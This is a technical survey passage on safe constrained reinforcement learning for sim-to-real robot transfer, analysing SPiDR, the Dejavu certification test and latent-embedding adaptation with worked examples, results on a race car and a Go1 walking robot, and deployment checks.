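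Anyone who repeats the experiment has to express the limit of 200 in the same units as the critic's estimates. If the step cost is at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted cost never exceeds 100, so a critic that estimates discounted cost would never trigger the limit, even when the undiscounted total over 500 steps is far above 200. The pseudocode also compares the reward divided by $\lambda$ with the violation, although the surrogate was defined for an objective cost. As a result, a policy that already earns a high reward is more likely to receive another update for reward, even if it violates the constraint. Converting the reward into a nonnegative cost, for example by subtracting it from its largest possible value, restores the intended behaviour.

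## Moving a constrained policy from simulation to hardware

Simulated tests rely on several conditions that don't hold on a real robot. Joint angles and speeds are continuous, so the engineer can't tabulate a worst case for every state and has to use neural networks, which most of the convergence theorems don't cover. The robot also observes only part of its state. It can measure its joint angles accurately, but it has no sensor for friction and has to estimate some speeds from noisy position measurements.

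Hardware trials are also scarce. SPiDR (As et al.) tested each race-car policy five times and each walking-robot policy ten times. If a policy completes ten runs without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26% per run. The constraint applies from the first step on hardware, but primal-dual and switching methods find the limit by crossing it, so they have to do that part of their learning in the simulator.

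### From tables to continuous control

Daniel Mankowitz and coauthors, along with Russel and colleagues, were among the first to bring robust constrained problems to deep reinforcement learning, according to As and colleagues. Their 2020 work offered practical methods for continuous control. Mankowitz also worked on the RWRL benchmark, from the same year, which adds safety constraints and changed dynamics to simulated tasks such as walking. Later methods were tested on it, including RAMU by Queeney and Benosman, which trains in a single simulator and gives bad outcomes extra weight when updating its value estimates. RAMU did well on the benchmark but has no formal safety guarantee.

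Other researchers add information before deployment. Kaushik and coauthors train several policies in simulation and choose among them with a cautious search on the real system. Hsu and coauthors fine-tune the policy in a second, more accurate simulator. SPiDR trains without real data or a second simulator.

### How SPiDR turns disagreement into a cost

SPiDR stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation". As in ordinary domain randomisation, each of many parallel runs follows one randomly drawn simulator. At every step, the algorithm also runs $n$ further simulators, with other values of friction, mass or motor strength, for a single step from the same state and action. It then replaces the constraint cost with

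$$\tilde c_1(s,a)=c_1(s,a)+\omega\,v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the $n$ predicted next states, summed over the coordinates of the state, and $\omega$ is a weight that the engineer chooses. Any method for ordinary constrained problems can then train the policy, since only the recorded cost has changed.

Suppose eight simulators predict the walking robot's tilt. When the robot stands still, they all predict the same tilt, so the penalty is zero. When it pushes off hard, four predict 0.1 radians and four predict 0.3, so the variance is 0.01. With $\omega=10$, the penalty adds 0.1 to the step's cost, a tenth of the cost of a stumble.

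The justification is a bound on the real cost. Let $P^*$ be the real dynamics, $P_\xi$ the simulator with settings $\xi$, and $W$ the Wasserstein-1 distance between their next-state distributions. Let $L$ be the steepest slope of the policy's real future constraint cost. Then

$$J_1(\pi,P^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[J_1(\pi,P_\xi)+\gamma HL\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\Big],$$

where $(s,a)$ follows the policy's discounted visits in simulator $\xi$. The reasoning is the same as for the IPM bound, with $LW$ as the largest effect of one step's error. A policy is therefore safe in reality if it meets the threshold with $\gamma L\max_\xi W$ added to the cost of every step.

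As and colleagues give this per-step penalty with another factor of $H$, apparently because they combine a normalised average with a discounted total. The guarantee still holds, since a larger penalty only makes the policy more cautious, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty is 100 times as large as the bound requires. In practice, the choice of $\omega$ compensates for the difference.

### What the guarantee assumes

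Computing the true Wasserstein distance requires real data, so SPiDR uses the variance instead. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the largest distance is at most a constant times $v$, plus a term for the remaining model error and a sampling term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

The theorem assumes that the real dynamics and every simulator lie within a small KL divergence of the average simulator. This assumption usually fails for deterministic simulators with continuously varied friction, because the divergence is infinite, as it was for KL balls. The theorem also requires a minimum spread of predicted next states for every state and action. Without it, simulators that all made the same mistake would have zero variance and appear perfect.

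Even when the assumptions hold, the sampling term is too large for the bound to be useful. With eight simulators and 95% confidence, it exceeds 1.7 times the diameter of the state space, while no Wasserstein distance can exceed the diameter. The theorem supports penalising the variance, but it doesn't certify a policy trained with so few simulators.

The variance also mixes disagreement between simulators with randomness in the outcomes. In As and colleagues' counterexample to domain randomisation, all the simulators agree, yet the random outcome gives a variance of 0.2475 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one. Adding the penalty in this example only tightens the threshold. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, only a penalty weight of 19.8 works. A smaller weight still lets the policy choose the unsafe action some of the time, and a larger one leaves no feasible policy.

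### SPiDR's penalty and the IPM penalty

Both penalties come from the identity that the difference between real and simulated cost equals $\gamma H$ times the average error in the expected cost of the next state. One can compute this average either with the simulated cost function over the states visited in reality or with the real cost function over the states visited in simulation.

The IPM bound uses a known slope, $\|\bar w\|_2$, which comes from the simulated value function. But how often the policy visits each state on the real system is unknown, so the radius has to hold everywhere. SPiDR's bound can weight each error by how often the policy encounters it in simulation, but it depends on the slope $L$ of the real cost function, which is unknown.

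The weighting can change whether a policy passes the safety threshold. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that the next-state error is 0.0002 for 90% of the policy's steps and 0.005 for the other 10%, such as hard push-offs. The average error is 0.00068, which adds 0.067 to the discounted cost. An IPM radius that covers every step has to be 0.005, which adds 0.495. A policy with a simulated cost of 1.0 passes the threshold of 1.1 under the first penalty but fails under the second.

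SPiDR's penalty differs between actions in the same state, unlike a uniform IPM penalty, so it can steer the robot away from movements that the simulators predict poorly. However, an engineer can measure an IPM radius from real transitions and so include errors that all the simulators share, which cannot be detected from their disagreement. One could combine the two by giving each state and action a radius proportional to the simulators' disagreement, subject to a minimum, and raising the proportionality constant and the minimum until the radii cover the errors measured on the robot.

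### Tests in simulation and on two robots

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR's transfer between simulators on four RWRL tasks, a navigation task and a race car, with five training runs each. They compared it with training in the nominal simulator, domain randomisation and RAMU. SPiDR satisfied the constraint on all six tasks, while nominal training and domain randomisation violated it on all six.

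The race car was the most realistic test, because the training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground while the test simulator included them. Only SPiDR satisfied the constraint there. Widening the randomised throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe. On the three tasks used to test ensemble size, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

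The first hardware test used a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The safety cost of a collision increased with speed. SPiDR satisfied the constraint and also scored higher on the objective than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. Ordinary training with a stricter threshold reduced the safety cost on the real car but didn't make it safe, even with a threshold of zero. The optimiser failed to find a policy that met the zero threshold, so the result doesn't show that every fixed margin would fail.

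The second robot tested by As and colleagues was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning. A step counted as unsafe if any joint was beyond 75% of its limit. Both SPiDR and domain randomisation kept unsafe steps within the safety limit in simulation, but only SPiDR did so on the robot. The result was the same when PPO replaced soft actor-critic as the learning algorithm. The robot's task performance dropped by a similar amount under both methods. With SPiDR, the robot completed all its trials without falling, whereas with RAMU it followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU had trained in only one simulator, so part of this difference may come from randomisation itself.

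These results are good evidence that the penalty works on two different machines. But the engineer still has to choose $\omega$, and the recommended procedure requires tests on the real robot. The engineer starts with a value that makes the average penalty about as large as the maximum step cost, then lowers it over successive tests until the measured cost is close to the threshold. The first deployment can be safe without real data if the starting value is large enough. Later deployments rely on measurements from five or ten noisy trials each, so a search that stops near the threshold can easily end slightly above it.

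### Certifying a policy before it acts

SPiDR's guarantee applies to a training procedure. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead tests each finished policy against data from the real system before the policy acts on that system. Its method, Dejavu, needs a baseline policy that is already operating safely. The simulator can be arbitrarily inaccurate because it only produces candidate policies.

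The test reweights the baseline's runs. Suppose that the baseline $\pi$ chooses quick and careful steps with equal probability, and the candidate $\tilde\pi$ chooses quick steps with probability 0.6. Each quick step in a recorded run then multiplies the run's weight by 1.2, and each careful step by 0.8. A stumble after two quick steps counts 1.44 times, since the candidate would produce that sequence 1.44 times as often. The weighted cost of a run is

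$$X=\sum_t\gamma^t\min\Big\{\prod_{i\le t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi(a_i|s_i)},\;w_{\max}\Big\}\,c_1(s_t,a_t).$$

Without the cap $w_{\max}$, its average equals the candidate's real constraint cost over the run. The test adds a small allowance for costs after the run ends.

The decision rule works like a bet that the candidate's cost is below the threshold. The capital starts at 1, grows after a run with a weighted cost below the threshold, and shrinks after a run above it. If the candidate is unsafe, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The engineer can therefore check after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, which an ordinary confidence interval for a fixed number of runs doesn't allow.

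The method covers an unlimited series of updates by dividing one error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a test passes, the method carries its share over to the next test. Data from a rejected candidate can still be used for later candidates. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5% for all tests together, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe. Under the method's assumptions, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was therefore at most 10%.

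The guarantee holds for any number of updates if the real dynamics stay fixed, the recorded runs are independent, and the candidate policy does not depend on the data used to test it. Gear wear violates the first condition because it changes the robot's dynamics.

Another problem is that the cap lowers the estimated cost whenever it takes effect. Tangri and Calliess set it to 2.72, which six quick steps in a row would exceed in the example. They assume the cap is never exceeded, penalise large policy changes to make this rare, and report how much of the total weight remains after capping. On average, 80% remained in a running task with a cost limit of 5. If that share were the same at every step, their bound would allow the estimate to be too low by 20. The formal guarantee therefore did not fully cover the experiments, although the policies' measured costs were consistent with it.

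The method also needs a lot of data. For the walking robot with a threshold of 1.1, a candidate whose true cost is 1.0, and runs of 1,000 steps, the lower bound of Tangri and Calliess gives an average of about 21,500 runs at the first test's error level of 1.9%. If each run takes 20 seconds, that is about five days of continuous walking. Most of these runs are needed because a weighted cost can be as high as 272, so the test must allow for rare disasters that haven't appeared in the data.

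All the tests ran in simulation, with a second simulator standing in for the real system. Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its error budget and earned more reward than the other safe methods on a running task, a navigation task and an icy grid, with 20 seeds each. An older certification method was safe but hardly improved its policy. Constrained policy optimisation, a trust-region method that learned directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but frequently violated the limit.

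SPiDR was also safe in these tests but earned less reward than Dejavu. It used no production data in the reported runs, while Dejavu used 8.7 to 9.6 million steps on the first two tasks. However, this comparison leaves out the production trials used to tune SPiDR's penalty. The recommended rule for setting the starting penalty weight can be far too cautious. On the running task, it gave 7, but the final weight was 0.1. On the icy grid, it gave 120, and no policy could meet the penalised constraint at that weight.

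### Inferring the real dynamics

A policy that treats every floor alike loses some reward that more training cannot recover. Suppose a long step earns 4 units more reward than a short one on a dry floor and 4 less on a wet one. Any fixed rule for choosing between them, even a random one, then averages at least 2 units below the best step on one of the floors. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, therefore let the policy infer which environment it is in.

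A neural encoder uses recorded transitions to summarise the environment in a short vector $z$, the latent embedding. The policy receives $z$ together with the state. Each transition contributes a normal distribution over $z$, and the encoder multiplies these distributions. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the result after 100 transitions has a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying them treats the transitions as independent evidence, so 100 nearly identical steps could make the standard deviation much too small.

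Let $z^*$ describe the real environment and $\hat z$ the inferred one, and let $\epsilon(N)$ be the expected distance between them after $N$ real transitions. The bound on the real constraint cost is

$$J_1\le b+L_z\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $L_z$ limits how fast a policy's cost changes with the environment's embedding. The reasoning takes two steps. Training makes the policy for $\hat z$ safe in an environment described by $\hat z$, and moving that policy to $z^*$ raises its cost by at most $L_z$ times the distance. (The printed proof assumes safety at $z^*$ and bounds the cost at $\hat z$, which is the wrong way round for deployment, but the same assumptions support the corrected version.) With $L_z=2$ and an average error of 0.1, a policy trained to a threshold of 1.1 could have a real cost of 1.3.

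To offset the extra term, Han and Feng make the policy more cautious at first. Its critic learns the distribution of future costs, and early in deployment the policy uses only the upper part of that distribution. If an action's four equally likely total costs are 0, 0, 1 and 3, the mean is 1 but the mean of the upper half is 2. An action that meets a threshold of 1.1 on the overall mean therefore fails, and the algorithm adjusts it until the upper-half estimate is low enough or it has made a fixed number of corrections. As $\hat z$ improves, the policy uses more of the distribution and becomes less cautious.

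The policy meets the threshold if this caution lowers the real cost by at least $L_z\epsilon(N)$, which is a demanding condition. Han and Feng prove that the cost estimate rises with the degree of caution, but not that the adjusted actions lower the real cost. Their theorem guarantees a suitable setting only after some minimum number of real transitions, and only if caution has a positive effect, so it doesn't cover the first steps, when the inference is worst. They also assume that the real environment lies within the range of training environments, that safety holds for every inferred embedding, and that error curves calibrated in simulation carry over to reality.

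Training used 2,048 simulated environments, and testing used 64 new ones with 10 seeds each. The table gives average costs and rewards for a navigation task and a driving task.

| Method | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Navigation: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Driving: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent embeddings | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 364.9 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 279.9 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405.3 |
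| Nominal training | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284.4 |
| Adversarial observations | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366.0 |

Only the adaptive method and SPiDR kept the cost within the limit in driving, and only the adaptive method did so in navigation. Without the initial caution, the adaptive method's navigation cost began above the limit and fell as transitions accumulated, as the bound predicts. The difference in driving reward between the top two rows is uncertain because their standard deviations are large (161 and 200). The last baseline trained against false observations, not changed dynamics, so the table contains no direct comparison with the kind of worst-case method discussed here.

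### Fixed protection or adaptation

| | Fixed worst-case protection | Adaptation after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | None during training, though measurements improve the radius or penalty | Recent transitions that reveal the present dynamics |
| Too cautious | The set covers conditions that this robot never meets | Inference stays uncertain, or the calibration exaggerates its error |
| Too trusting | Every simulator omits the same physics | The encoder is confidently wrong, or conditions change faster than it learns |

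A fixed policy that allows for ice will make a robot walk slowly even in a warehouse that is always dry. An adaptive policy can let the robot speed up after a few minutes, but the robot may then reach a wet patch while the policy still estimates that the floor is dry. Han and Feng study environments that are unknown but constant, and leave the detection of sudden changes to future work. Fixed protection seems necessary for hazards that arrive without warning, while adaptation is better suited to lasting differences, such as the weight of a permanently mounted load.

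Narrowing the uncertainty set and certifying a policy work well in sequence. The engineer can start with a policy trained against a wide set, run it cautiously on the hardware, and use the recorded transitions to narrow the set. A new policy trained against the narrower set then becomes a candidate for certification. The runs used to narrow the set must be separate from those used for certification, because otherwise the candidate would depend on its own test data.

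An adaptive policy is harder to certify. The rule for updating $\hat z$ must stay fixed during the test, and both policies need known action probabilities. Han and Feng's actor is deterministic, so with continuous actions the baseline would almost never take exactly the same action, and the weights would be undefined. Adding a little randomness to the actor would solve this, but the noise must also be safe.

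### Checks for the first real runs

Before the first run, the engineer should check that the robot can measure its own constraint cost. For the Go1, As and colleagues chose joint positions partly because the robot's sensors measure them reliably without extra filtering. If a stumble detector misses one stumble in five, a true cost of 1.3 is measured as 1.04 and seems to meet the threshold of 1.1.

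The next check uses real transitions recorded from an older controller or slow manual operation. Each simulator should start from the recorded state and apply the recorded action. If the real next state often lies outside the range of predictions while the simulators agree, they share an error that SPiDR's penalty is unlikely to cover. The same records can confirm the radius of an IPM set. Feeding recorded observations to the exported policy on the robot's computer and comparing its actions with those from training can also catch a wrong unit or joint order, which can look like a failure of robustness.

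The first policy run on the robot should be the most cautious one that still performs the task. The robot should have an independent emergency stop and a safe controller ready to take over. Trials should start with short runs at low speed. To compare policies fairly, the engineer should give them all the same sequence of commands, as in the Go1 trials. The engineer should also decide beforehand which measured cost will end the trial, because it is tempting to explain away the first violation.

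A few clean runs justify only a slightly harder test. Even if the walking robot never stumbles, it takes about 670 runs of 1,000 steps to establish that the expected cost is below 1.1, because a rare fall could add up to 100 to the cost of one run. This figure assumes that the engineer applies the betting test with the settings of Tangri and Calliess, at an error level of 2.5% and without reweighting the runs. Until those runs are complete, the case for safety rests mainly on the simulators, the safety margin and the emergency stop.

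The engineer has to keep monitoring the robot after that. They can compare each day's prediction errors with those from the first runs, separately for each floor, load and battery level. If the errors exceed the range seen in the first runs, the robot should return to the cautious policy, and any certificate based on the earlier dynamics no longer applies.
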